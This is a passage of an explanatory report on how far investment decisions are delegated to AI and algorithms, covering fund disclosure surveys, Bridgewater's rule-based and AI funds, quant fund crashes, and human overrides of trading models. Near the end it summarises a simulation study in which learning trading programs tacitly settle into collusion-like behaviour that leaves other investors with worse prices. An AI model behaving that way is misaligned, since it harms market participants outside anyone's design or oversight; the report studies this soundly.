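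AI was the main driver of investment decisions in only about 30% of the funds. These were mostly small and together held 5% of the assets. ESMA acknowledges that classifying the funds took some judgement. It counted a fund that relied primarily on a deep-learning model to score stocks, but not one whose manager used machine learning "to help identify stocks". A third of the funds had AI or machine learning in their names, but AI mainly determined the strategy in only about half of those.

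Declared use of AI is similarly rare among funds in the United States. ESMA cites a 2024 search by Praxmarer and Simon, which covered 155,630 filings from 44,582 US mutual funds and found 103 funds that declared using AI at some stage of investing. That is 0.23% of the funds, compared with 0.33% in the EU. The US search also included natural language processing (methods for analysing text). ESMA searched for this separately and found nine more funds.

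Both searches find only what funds disclose. Investor documents describe a fund's strategy but rarely list the tools its analysts use, so ESMA thinks many managers use AI for intermediate steps without mentioning it. In surveys ESMA cites, 54% of asset managers worldwide already use AI in their strategies or research, though only 14% see it as a key part of the investment process. These are percentages of managers, so they could be high even if the assets involved were small. Still, the gap between 54% and 0.1% suggests a good deal of undisclosed use. ESMA's sample also has little data on alternative funds, the EU category that includes hedge funds, and its count stops in early 2024. ESMA found little sign that funds exaggerate their use of AI.

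### How much people review

The closest to direct evidence of what people check before money is invested is a survey from the third quarter of 2025, published in ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026). The 728 firms that responded reported 836 uses of AI, about half of them already in production. Most were support tasks such as drafting, summarising and writing code. Nineteen involved portfolio optimisation, ten algorithmic trading and three high-frequency trading. Firms described 5% of the uses, or about 42, as having the human "out of the loop". Among uses involving agents, the figure was 10%.

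The 95% is a share of the uses ESMA counted, so it doesn't show how much capital people review. A tool that translates emails counts the same as a model that trades €10 billion. The 42 uses without a human could all be translation tools, or they could include every one of the trading models. Firms also classified themselves, and a firm where one person approves 500 trades a day would probably say that a human is in the loop.

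The sample is also lopsided. Firms in Portugal and Malta sent 319 of the responses, or 44%, while those in Luxembourg, Europe's largest fund centre, sent five. A third of the firms had ten staff or fewer. Among large firms, 96% were using AI or planning to, while 65% of the smallest had no use for it, so a sample weighted by assets would almost certainly have shown more AI use. It's harder to guess whether it would have shown less human review, since large firms have more to automate but also more people to check the results.

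Commodity trading advisers (CTAs), hedge funds that mostly trade futures, provide some indirect evidence. Aurum says they typically have "straight through processing" from signal to execution, so nobody has to approve each order. Its database has 200 CTAs with $122 billion. People at these firms can presumably still stop a model or cut its limits. But if Aurum's description is right, around $100 billion in this one strategy trades without order-by-order approval, many times the assets of all the EU funds that disclose using AI.

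### Aladdin and the capital that algorithms inform

An algorithm can influence far more money than it allocates. BlackRock uses its Aladdin system to manage portfolios and measure their risk, and also sells it to other investors. Wikipedia's *Aladdin (BlackRock)* gives BlackRock's figure of about $25 trillion on the platform in December 2025, up from $11 trillion in 2013. BlackRock managed $14 trillion at the end of 2025. If all of that was on Aladdin, other firms had about $11 trillion there, roughly twice the assets of the hedge fund industry.

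On the scale of delegation, Aladdin informs investment decisions rather than making them, so the $25 trillion managed on it shouldn't be counted as allocated by algorithms. BlackRock's *Investment solutions for asset managers* promises to help managers "make more informed investment decisions", and its *Aladdin Client Forum* lists human judgement next to AI as part of the platform.

Information that many investors share can still lead them to trade in the same direction. If a shared risk model raised its volatility estimate for an asset from 20% to 22%, every fund using the textbook sizing formula would want to cut a 25% holding to about 21% on the same day, and a person might approve every sale. Real clients have different mandates and can ignore the estimate, so the effect should be weaker. How much weaker depends on how many of them act mechanically on Aladdin's estimates, which the $25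 trillion figure doesn't show.

### What disclosure would settle the count

Regulators could answer most of these questions by asking funds directly. American advisers with at least $150 million in private funds already report to the SEC on a document called Form PF. The SEC's *Private Fund Statistics* (2024) uses the reports to publish figures on the number of funds, their assets, who owns them, their strategies and what they invest in. None of these categories sorts funds by how much a machine decides. For that, each fund would have to report:

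- its net assets, exposure and yearly trading, split by whether a person or a model chose the positions;
- how much of the trading a person approved before the order went out;
- how often people rejected or changed a proposed trade;
- whether the model followed written rules or learned from data.

The number of rejected trades would probably be the most useful figure, because a supervisor could look more closely at a fund whose staff approved 100,000 trades in a year and rejected none.

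"Value" would need a careful definition. SIFMA AMG (2026), a trade group for asset managers, complained that Form PF's definition mixes market values with notional amounts, the size of the position a derivative represents. The systematic fund in the example above has futures with a notional amount of $200 million but a market value close to zero, so its positions could be counted as $300 million or $500 million, depending on which measure is used.

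In 2026 the SEC and the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, proposed collecting less data from private fund advisers. They would raise the size at which advisers must file Form PF and drop the question on monthly turnover, the form's closest measure of trading volume. Advisers had to prepare for two sets of rules at once. The law firm Debevoise's *Form PF Amendments Signal Slimmer Private Fund Reporting* (2026) noted in May that the deadline for some earlier changes was still 1 October 2026, even though the new proposal would revise or scrap some of them.

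## Bridgewater's written decision rules and its AI fund

Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund firm in Connecticut, would be hard to classify even with better SEC forms. It says its computers apply investment rules that its people have written down over several decades, and since 2024 it has also run a fund that relies mainly on machine learning. *Bridgewater Associates, LP Form ADV Part 1A and Part 2A brochure* (2026), a summary of its SEC filings, lists all 133 of its accounts as "discretionary", which legally means only that Bridgewater can trade without asking the client first.

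### From a reason to a position

Ray Dalio founded Bridgewater in 1975. In 1982 he predicted a depression, but the stock market rose, and he lost so much that he had to let his staff go and borrow $4,000 from his father. In his book *Principles* (2017), Dalio describes how he learned to check himself by writing down his reasons when he took a position and reviewing how well they had held up when he closed it. Later he realised that he could turn the reasons into formulas and run old data through them.

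Rob Copeland, a journalist who wrote a critical history of the firm called *The Fund* (2023), gives an example of the rules that came out of this: if interest rates fall in a country, bet against its currency. With invented numbers, the steps would go roughly like this:

1. Write down the reason. Lower rates make deposits in the currency less attractive, so some investors sell it and move their money elsewhere.
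2. State it as a criterion. "Rates have fallen" is too vague for a computer. "If the country's two-year rate has dropped by half a percentage point against the American rate in three months, expect the currency to lose 2% over the next year" is precise enough.
3. Test it on past data and other countries. If the idea came from Britain in the 1990s, a researcher tries it on the 1970s and on Canada, Australia and Japan, and studies the failures. In late 2008 the Federal Reserve cut rates almost to zero and the dollar rose, because frightened investors wanted dollars. The rule may need an exception for panics.
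4. Let the system generate the position. With volatility of 10% and risk aversion of 4, the textbook sizing formula gives −0.02/(4 × 0.01) = −0.5, a short position worth half the portfolio. If a rule about trade balances forecasts a 1% gain for the same currency and the system adds the two forecasts, the short position shrinks to a quarter.

The rules then determine whether to sell the currency, but people chose the half point, the three months and the way to combine the two rules. Dalio writes that he ran the computer's decisions alongside his own and investigated when they differed. Usually he had overlooked something, but sometimes the computer lacked a criterion, which he then added.

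Testing a rule on other countries adds limited evidence because their markets move together. If a rule's results in ten countries have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent tests. A researcher who remembers the 2008 crisis will also tend to write rules that would have survived it.

### Pure Alpha and All Weather

Bridgewater's two best-known strategies both follow written rules, but only Pure Alpha depends on forecasts of which assets will do well. It combines many bets, aiming for high returns whether markets rise or fall. If one rule has a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, sixteen such rules with uncorrelated returns have a combined ratio of 0.2 × √16, or 0.8. If the rules' returns have a correlation of 0.3, the combined ratio is only about 0.34. Adding a rule that behaves differently from the others can therefore raise the combined ratio more than improving an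 existing rule.

All Weather makes no such forecasts. It spreads its risk across assets that respond differently to surprises in growth and inflation. Suppose shares have volatility of 16%, bonds have 5%, and the two are uncorrelated. In a conventional portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, shares account for 96% of the variance. For shares and bonds to contribute equally to the variance, the fund would hold about 24% in shares and 76% in bonds. That portfolio has volatility of 5.4%, so a fund aiming for 10% would borrow until it held about $1.86 of assets for every dollar of clients' money. All Weather's real formula covers more assets and economic conditions.

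### Rules for people

Dalio also wrote hundreds of principles about how colleagues should work together, and these are better known than the trading rules. One is believability-weighted voting, in which everyone votes, but the votes of people with a good record on that kind of question count for more. If seven people with a weight of 1 oppose a plan and three with a weight of 3 support it, the plan wins by nine to seven. Bridgewater built an app for this, the Dot Collector, in which people rate each other on qualities such as creativity during meetings.

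This system differs from the investment rules, though Dalio describes both as algorithms. Colleagues might well use a vote to settle an argument about a new trading rule. But the rule must then be tested against decades of prices that nobody at Bridgewater controlled, while a believability score depends on the opinions of colleagues, some of whom may want to please the boss. Good returns at Pure Alpha would be weak evidence that the scores were accurate.

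### Copeland's criticism

Copeland reports that the software treated Dalio as the baseline for believability in the most important categories, so bad ratings from staff could not move him from the top. He also says that only a small inner circle knew how Pure Alpha traded, and that Dalio himself made the investment decisions. Many of the rules were simple, some did little more than follow trends, and rivals with powerful computers eventually caught up.

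Lawyers for Dalio and Bridgewater rejected this and said the system made the decisions 98% of the time. Dalio called the book sensational and inaccurate.

Even if the 98% figure is exactly right, it doesn't settle the argument. Suppose a fund changes 1,000 positions in a month and people decide 20 of them. If each of those 20 trades is twenty times as large as each of the others, people decided 29% of the money traded. Also, a person who can rewrite a rule before the fund trades on it has no need to override it. A log of overrides and rule changes, with dates and amounts, would show which side was closer to the truth. Without one, readers have to weigh insiders' accounts against the firm's.

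The dispute is mostly about the past, because Dalio stopped making investment decisions in 2020 and sold his last stake in 2025 (Sen, 2025). But people still matter to the results. Bridgewater warns clients in its Form ADV brochure that it depends substantially on the "skill, judgment and expertise" of key staff, though many firms give similar warnings.

### AIA Labs

Greg Jensen, Bridgewater's co-chief investment officer, began thinking about machine learning in 2012 and hired Jasjeet Sekhon, a Yale statistician, to lead the work in 2018. In 2023 the firm set up a separate division, AIA Labs, named after its "artificial investment associate". It first tried the AI strategy on about $100 million from its Pure Alpha fund. The AI fund opened on 1 July 2024 with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients, according to *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning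 for decision-making* (Basak, 2024).

The fund started with technology Bridgewater had been building for more than a decade, and the firm planned to add models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. Bridgewater has not said how much each contributes to a trade. Jensen told Basak that language models hallucinate and don't know what greed or fear is, which suggests he didn't want to rely on them alone. The firm had tested its systems on questions such as what would happen to asset prices if Donald Trump won the 2024 election and raised tariffs on Chinese goods.

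Bridgewater has since trained more specialised models of its own. On its page *AIA Labs*, it reports that even the simplest parts of an investor's job were surprisingly hard for language models. It trained a model, which rivals can't rent, to pick out relevant information. It says this model beat the leading general models at a fraction of the cost.

Bridgewater improves AIA using feedback from its experienced investors, a large collection of their written reasoning about markets, and a database covering centuries of economic history. The AI fund therefore learns partly from the same people and ideas that produced the written rules. Bridgewater's human investors also use AI, including a "Pocket Analyst" that does hours of exploratory research in minutes. Jensen is in charge of both Pure Alpha and the AI fund, according to Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen*. Because of these overlaps, comparing the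 two is a poor test of people against machines.

Sekhon is now chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind but remains on Bridgewater's board, according to Bridgewater. Oliver Simon, who has been with AIA since it began, leads its investment strategy.

### What the forecasting paper found

AIA Labs has published the method behind one of its systems. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a program that estimates the probability of events from news and other text. It works in three steps:

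1. Ten language-model agents research the question separately. Each decides what to search for and follows up on what it finds.
2. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements between them and runs more searches to settle these. If it is highly confident in its revised estimate, that replaces the average of the ten. Otherwise the average stands.
3. A formula pushes the answer away from 50%, because language models hedge too much.

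The formula is log(q/(1 − q)) = √3 × log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimate before the correction and q is the estimate after it. It turns 60% into about 67% and 85% into about 95%.

The paper measures accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Raising a forecast from 60% to 67% improves the score from 0.16 to 0.11 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.36 to 0.45 if it doesn't. The correction therefore helps only if the original forecasts are usually on the right side of 50%.

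| Forecaster | ForecastBench (498 questions) | Prediction markets (1,610 forecasts) |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1258 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 | – |
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.1221 | 0.1324 |
| General public | 0.1451 | – |
| Market price | – | 0.1106 |
| AIA Forecaster and market price combined | – | 0.106 |

ForecastBench is a public set of forecasting questions, and superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. The program's lead over the superforecasters was too small to be statistically meaningful, so the paper reports a tie. The program still did far better than earlier language-model systems.

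For an investor, the comparison with market prices matters more, because a fund can't profit from information the price already reflects. The program's forecasts were worse than the market's, but the best combination of the two gave the program a weight of about a third and beat the market price alone by about 4%. With that weight, a market forecast of 50% and a program forecast of 80% combine to about 60%. So the program's forecasts contained information that the market price didn't reflect, at least on these questions. It is less clear whether a trader could have made money from it, since Alur and colleagues ignore trading costs, and prediction markets are tiny compared with those for government bonds and currencies.

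When the program is tested on past events, its searches may turn up articles written after the event. The researchers estimated that this happened in about 1.65% of search results. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with several suspect results, the score worsened by only about half a percent. They also tested the program on live markets, where nobody could know the answer. On the 64 markets that had closed by the end of the test, it scored 0.1002 against the market's 0.1111 (lower is better), but 64 markets are too few to show a real difference. Without search, it scored 0.3609, worse than answering 50% every time.

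### Returns since 2023

Most of the published figures for the fund's returns come from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. In 2025, up to 29 December, the AI fund made 11.9% and Pure Alpha made 33%, according to Sen. *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025* (Kumar, 2026) gives 11% and 34% for the full year. Both funds gained 8.1% in the first half of 2026, according to *Bridgewater’s flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility* (Sen, 2026). By late September the AI fund was up 16.4% for the year and Pure Alpha 18.4%, according to *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (Hedgeweek, 2026).

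Part of the gap in 2025 reflects different levels of risk. Institutional Investor refers to an "18% volatility" version of Pure Alpha and to the AI fund as "AIA15", which presumably means a volatility target of 15%. At Pure Alpha's level of risk, the AI fund's 11.9% return would have been roughly 14%, still less than half of Pure Alpha's. The AI fund also trailed All Weather, which made 20% without using forecasts, and the average macro hedge fund, which had gained about 15% by the end of November.

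The AI fund had a disappointing year by comparison, but one year is weak evidence about which approach is better. If the two funds hit their volatility targets, had equal expected returns and moved independently, the difference between their yearly returns would have a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. A gap of at least 21 points in either direction would then occur in more than one year in three. If their returns had a correlation of 0.5, it would still occur in about one year in five.

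A single year's return can be misleading, as it has been for Pure Alpha. The fund lost 7.6% in 2023, two years before its record gain, and made less than 3% a year between 2012 and 2024. The AI fund's average return is also unsettled. One good quarter raised its annualised return since late 2023 from 11.3% at the end of June 2026 to 13.2% three months later. That average also seems to include the months when the strategy was a $100 million trial inside Pure Alpha.

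### How big the AI fund is

Reports of the fund's size vary, partly because they measure different things. Sen called it a $5 billion fund at the end of 2025, and Kumar wrote that it had raised more than $5 billion. It managed about $4.5 billion by July 2026 and slightly more by October, when it made up between 4% and 5% of Bridgewater's assets. If the fund raised more than $5 billion, made money and then held $4.5 billion, it must have returned some money to investors, unless one of the figures is imprecise.

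In its August 2026 regulatory filing (Form ADV), Bridgewater lists two AIA trading companies with gross assets of $3.68 billion and $3.28 billion. The $6.96 billion total is higher than the press figures, but it includes assets bought with borrowed money. For the whole firm, Bridgewater reports $150.2 billion to the SEC on a similar gross basis, but only $102.4 billion of client assets. If the same ratio holds for the AIA companies, their total corresponds to about $4.7 billion of clients' money, close to the press figures. The fund's ratio could be different, so the match may be partly coincidence.

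Bridgewater (2025) reported that one AIA fund had sold $550 million to two investors, and Bridgewater (2026) reported $100 million for another, also from two investors. Each notice covers a single legal entity, so relying on just one would badly underestimate the total. Adding up all the entities could count the same money twice if some invest through others. The best estimate of the total for 2026 is probably $4.5 billion to $5 billion, more than double what the fund started with.

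### Which decisions are written, learned or personal

In Pure Alpha, people write the rules that produce forecasts and positions, although AI now helps with the research. In All Weather, they write the formula that balances the risks. In the AI fund, the forecasts mostly come from models trained on data and human feedback. Bridgewater's Form ADV brochure says that some strategies use AI directly to make investment and asset allocation decisions, so AI can also set the size of the fund's positions.

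People still make other decisions. Nir Bar Dea, the chief executive, restricted new money into Pure Alpha and returned some to clients because he thought a smaller fund would do better. An investment committee led by Jensen, Bob Prince and Karen Karniol-Tambour oversees risk and decides which people or systems have authority to invest. When the AI fund launched, Jensen said people would help manage risk, gather data and execute trades.

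The committee can presumably stop an AIA trade. Bridgewater has not said publicly whether anyone reviews each trade before it goes out, or how often people have blocked one. Staff compare positions with clients' guidelines every day, but that check would not catch a bad bet within the limits.

Jensen said in 2024 that investors often asked how Bridgewater would stop the machine from getting out of control. Bridgewater warns in its brochure that as AI takes on more complex tasks, its opacity can make review harder. The firm also tells clients it generally does not expect to disclose the software errors it detects, so a client could have a month of poor returns without learning that a bug had caused them.

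## What people do when quant funds lose money together

Bridgewater has not published how often its staff block the AI fund's trades, and few other quant firms release such figures. Most public evidence about overrides comes from the occasional weeks when many quant funds lose money at once. Managers then have to decide quickly whether to trust their models, and a few talk about it afterwards.

### How one fund's selling becomes everyone's loss

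Quant funds can end up in the same trades even though each firm keeps its methods secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, point out that quant managers study the same historical data and so find the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to do well. Many also get their risk models from the same few vendors.

Suppose several funds each have $100 million from clients. Each owns $200 million of shares that its model likes and has sold short $200 million of shares that it dislikes, and the lists are much the same everywhere. Losses could then spread like this:

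1. One fund needs cash, perhaps because it lost money on something unrelated, such as mortgages. It sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it shorted.
2. The shares that all the funds own fall by 2%, and the shares that they have all shorted rise by 2%. The market index barely moves.
3. Each of the other funds loses $4 million on either side, or 8% of its clients' money.
4. Each fund now has $92 million supporting $400 million of positions, so its leverage has risen from 4 to about 4.35. If its limit is 4, it has to close $32 million of positions.
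5. To do that, it sells the same shares and buys back the same shorts as the first fund did. Prices move further, and the funds lose money again.
6. The losses stop when the funds have cut back enough, or when investors with spare cash notice the odd prices and trade the other way.

At this leverage, a fund has to make four dollars of trades for every dollar it loses. This can happen even if the models' predictions about companies are all correct.

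### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most respected quant funds lost more than seemed possible based on their models. AQR, Barclays Global Investors, D.E. Shaw and Goldman Sachs were among the managers that disclosed significant losses, according to Risk.net's *Billion-dollar losses as quant funds battle volatility surge*. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month to that point.

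Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. The weight of each share is

w = −(R − A)/N

Here R is the share's return the day before, A is the average return of all the shares, and N is the number of shares. A share that trailed the average by three percentage points gets a position three times as large as one that trailed by one point. The strategy makes money when the previous day's price moves partly reverse and loses money when they continue, as they would if a large fund spent days selling the same shares.

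Before trading costs, this strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% a day in 2007. Khandani and Lo argue that funds made up for such declines by borrowing more. The strategy would have needed leverage of almost 9 to 1 in 2007 to earn as much as it had in 1998 with 2 to 1. Khandani and Lo therefore also calculated its returns with leverage of 8 to 1, which are four times its returns with 2 to 1.

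| Day in August 2007 | Return at 2 to 1 | Return at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

On the Tuesday and Wednesday, stock and bond markets were fairly calm, and other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses. Together with Friday's rebound, this suggests somebody was selling a large quant portfolio in a hurry. If the models had stopped working, the rebound would be hard to explain. Khandani and Lo suspect that a fund or bank trading desk with losses elsewhere had to raise cash. They call this hypothesis tentative because their evidence is indirect.

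In a second paper, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2010) added transactions data and identified two bursts of selling. One lasted 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August, and the other ran from the market's opening on 6 August until 1pm. They concluded that the wider trouble began in July and continued until the end of the year, despite Friday's rebound.

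### Simons breaks his own rule

Jim Simons overrode Renaissance's computer in August 2007, according to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 biography of him, although he used to say the firm never did this. According to Jewish Insider's summary, *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019), Simons was scared and did not know whether the firm could survive much more. He decided to sell more of its share positions until the market settled down, which met with scepticism.

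The blog The Reformed Broker gives a different account. In its version, Medallion, Renaissance's best-known fund, lost almost $1 billion, or about a fifth of its value, within days. Executives got ready to sell, but the market rebounded while they were still "on the verge of capitulating". The fund recovered and finished 2007 up 85.9%. Neither account includes how much Renaissance sold on which day, so nobody outside the firm can work out how much the decision cost or saved.

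The table below uses Khandani and Lo's simulation to estimate roughly how $100 invested on Monday evening at 8 to 1 leverage would have fared, ignoring trading costs. The last column assumes that Friday brought another loss like Thursday's instead of a rebound.

| What the manager does | Thursday evening | Friday evening | Friday evening without the rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps leverage at 8 to 1 | $74.9 | $92.6 | $66.3 |
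| Halves leverage on Wednesday evening | $79.7 | $89.2 | $75.2 |
| Halves leverage on Thursday evening | $74.9 | $83.8 | $70.6 |
| Sells everything on Thursday evening | $74.9 | $74.9 | $74.9 |

Doing nothing turned out to be the best choice, but a manager on Wednesday evening didn't know that prices would rebound on Friday. Halving the leverage then cost $3.4 if prices recovered and saved $8.9 if they didn't, so it was worth doing if the chance of another bad day was more than about 28%. A fund that has lost a third of its money may not be allowed to wait, because its lenders can close its positions.

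Khandani and Lo call the cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous" because they were sensible for each fund, but so many managers made them at once that they probably caused much of Thursday's loss.

### The forms an override takes

Overrides differ in how much the person claims to know:

- **Cutting total risk.** The manager shrinks every position, as Simons reportedly did. This is quick, and the manager doesn't need an opinion about which forecast is wrong.
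- **Removing a stock.** Someone blocks a particular trade because of a fact that the model lacks. At the Dutch manager Robeco, analysts take a last look at purchases for the quant credit funds and ask, "Did the model do anything stupid?", Institutional Investor reported. They look for things like fraud or lawsuits and do not recheck the model's own work.
- **Switching off a model.** This implies that the model has stopped working, or that nobody can tell whether it has.
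- **Changing the model later.** Researchers add a rule or a new source of data once the crisis has passed. They can test the change on old prices, but they may end up with a model that handles the last crisis well and the next one badly. Firms also need to control who can make such changes, as the case of the altered models at Two Sigma shows.

A risk limit is a sort of override that people write in advance. When a fund hits its leverage limit, it sells without anyone deciding to that day, because someone chose the limit months earlier. Simons's objection to overrides doesn't apply to a written limit, since a researcher can include the limit when testing the strategy. But other funds may have similar limits and hit them on the same day.

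### Summer 2025

The next big shared loss to be widely studied was much slower. Quant equity managers lost about 4.2% from June to late July 2025, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate quoted in MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025). American shares rose by about 8% in that period, and stockpickers avoided similar losses.

MSCI, which sells risk models, found that shares in many heavily shorted companies had done well while those in profitable companies lagged, which hurts funds that own profitable companies and short weak ones. The losses were also larger than a standard risk model would predict. Such a model adds together the separate effects of each characteristic, but shares that were both heavily shorted and volatile rose by more than the sum of the two effects. Almost half of the most heavily shorted shares were also highly volatile, which means many funds could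 have had the same unexpected losses.

MSCI also found that shares with similar characteristics had started to move together less, a sign that some funds were leaving crowded positions. It didn't have data on the funds' holdings, so it couldn't tell whether risk limits forced the sales or managers chose to make them.

### June and July 2026

When systematic funds and stockpickers both lost money in mid-2026, Goldman Sachs described the stockpickers as having "aggressively" fled AI-related trades, in a note that Mackenzie and Cooper reported. Systematic funds' gain for the year fell from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% on 8 July, according to Goldman, and stockpickers lost 2.2% over the same period. Leverage across hedge funds fell to its lowest in a year.

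Quant funds kept losing money until they hit their risk limits and had to cut positions together, while stockpickers chose to reduce their AI holdings, according to *动量崩塌、韩股巨震，量化基金面临2025年8月以来最惨回撤！*, a report by 鲍 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Most of the quant funds' losses came from their short positions. The report also quotes an analyst who thought that volatility was forcing out funds with "value at risk" limits, which cap the amount a fund expects to lose on a bad day. When volatility rises, such a fund must shrink its positions even if it hasn't lost any money.

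By 28 July, stockpickers focused on Asia had lost an average of 18.6% for the month, according to Goldman figures in 金融界's *高盛：因AI概念股暴跌 亚洲股票对冲基金遭遇史上最大月度回撤* (2026). They had crowded into the same AI hardware companies, such as SK Hynix and Samsung, without relying on a model. Their losses make it hard to conclude that the people beat the machines by getting out early.

Goldman called July's reversal in China a "quant quake". Falling prices led lenders to close out positions that investors had bought with borrowed money, which pushed prices down further. A fund run by Jupiter Research Capital in Hong Kong had lost about 43% for the month by 24 July, according to Hedgeweek's *Jupiter quant hedge fund tumbles more than 40% amid AI-driven market sell-off* (2026). It reportedly used leverage of two to four times and had gained about 60% in the first five months of the year. Ignoring June's return,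 an investor who had held the fund since the start of January would have been down about 9%. Hedgeweek did not report whether anyone at Jupiter tried to intervene.

According to industry data reported by Wu (2026) in *Quant funds blamed for China’s market decline. Data suggests they softened fall*, several large quant funds were net buyers on some of the worst days of a decline that some investors blamed entirely on quant funds. A Shanghai investment manager told Wu that these funds buy when prices fall and sell when they rise, to keep their exposure fixed. If a fund wants to hold exactly $300 million of shares and they fall by 5%, it automatically buys $15 million more, which steadies the market. A fund with the same holding that keeps its leverage fixed at 3 to 1 automatically sells $30 million, which destabilises the market.

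### October 2026

In October, human stockpickers lost 3.5% and systematic funds lost 3.6%. It was the first month since Goldman's records began in 2016 in which both lost more than 3%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), also citing Goldman, reports that stockpicking, systematic and multi-strategy funds all lost more than 0.8% on the same day three times in 2026. That had not happened from the pandemic to the end of 2025.

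These figures weaken the idea that crowding is mainly a problem with algorithms. In 2007 the losses fell almost entirely on quant funds, because their models had led them to the same shares. In 2026 enthusiasm for AI companies led stockpickers to make much the same trades as models that follow recent winners.

Not every fund lost money. D.E. Shaw's main fund gained 0.7% in October and the quant firm Quantedge gained 7.2%, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*. Renaissance gained 6%, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. These funds may have held different positions, borrowed less or overridden their models successfully, but the returns alone can't show which.

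### Do overrides help?

Psychological research gives reason to be suspicious when people override an algorithm after a loss. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), ran five experiments in which people watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither. One task was to predict how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. People seem to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes similar mistakes.

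A fund manager's problem is harder. The algorithms in the experiments really were better, and the forecasts didn't change how the students behaved. But a trading model can stop working permanently once rivals find the same pattern. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that her model still works, and a loss this large is five times as likely if it doesn't. After the loss, the chance that it has stopped working rises from 10% to about 36%, so cutting back a little could be reasonable.

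Her decision should depend partly on what happened at other funds. If similar funds lost money on the same day while the market was calm, forced selling is a good explanation, and the loss is much weaker evidence about whether her model works. The loss is a reason to worry about leverage, since the selling may continue, but a poor reason to replace the model.

The few results that firms have published on overrides are encouraging but hard to check. Northern Trust's head of quantitative research told Institutional Investor that portfolio managers' decisions accounted for a third of the excess returns on one long-running small-company strategy. He gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which a person could react to well before they showed up in the historical data. But this is one strategy that the firm chose to mention, and a firm would be less likely to discuss overrides that had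 reduced its returns.

Overrides are probably easiest to justify when they use a fact the model doesn't have, such as a new lawsuit. Cutting total risk can also make sense for a leveraged fund that might not survive another week of losses, even if it lowers the average return. I expect overrides that replace the model's forecast with a manager's hunch to do worst, given the evidence since Meehl comparing formulas with experts.

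Holding on can also drive clients away. AQR kept its preference for cheap shares through the slump that followed Asness's badly timed call in late 2019. Cheap shares eventually recovered, but many clients had already left. AQR is an imperfect example of a firm trusting its model, though, because of that call.

Dietvorst and his colleagues later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A fund might therefore benefit from letting managers cut any position by, say, up to 10%. Managers could do only limited damage if they were wrong, and might be less tempted to switch the model off.

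### Models that converge by learning

In 2007, people chose the patterns that the funds traded on. Economists worried about many similar models acting together have warned that models that learn for themselves could converge in new ways. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which several well-informed trading programs learn by trial and error. The programs made more money than they should have been able to make under competition, though they didn't communicate and weren't designed to cooperate.

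Dou and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. In the first, each program learns to trade cautiously as long as prices suggest that the others are doing the same. If a price move suggests that one of them has traded aggressively, they all trade aggressively for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable. This works when there is little random trading to mask an aggressive trade and many other investors largely ignore information about the asset's value.

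The second way, "over-pruning", needs no punishment. Suppose trading aggressively earns a program 3 on average and trading cautiously earns it 2, but luck can add or subtract 10. If its first few aggressive trades are unlucky, the program may stop making them and never correct its low estimate of what they earn. When all the programs end up trading cautiously this way, prices reflect less of their information and their profits stay high.

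The columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says there is none. That matters for deciding whether anyone has broken the law, but other investors get worse prices whatever the behaviour is called. A more serious limitation is that the paper's traders are simulated and its market is simple, and nobody has shown that real funds behave this way.

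The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has published some evidence on real funds. In *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability*, Leung, Wong and Lu (2025) searched the prospectuses of 87,090 equity funds and classed 4,827 of them as using AI. That share, 5.5%, is higher than ESMA's 0.33%, partly because they used a longer list of search terms. They then compared 2,698 of these funds with similar funds that didn't mention AI, using monthly holdings from January 2022 to June 2024.

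The AI funds did trade more alike. When other AI funds increased their holdings of an asset by 1%, a typical AI fund increased its own by about 0.18%, compared with 0.14% among the other funds. But they didn't all sell in stressed months:

| Type of fund | Change in holdings of risky assets in stressed months |
|---|---|
| Uses AI to predict asset values | about +2% |
| Uses AI to read market sentiment | about −11% |
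| Does not mention AI | about −2% |

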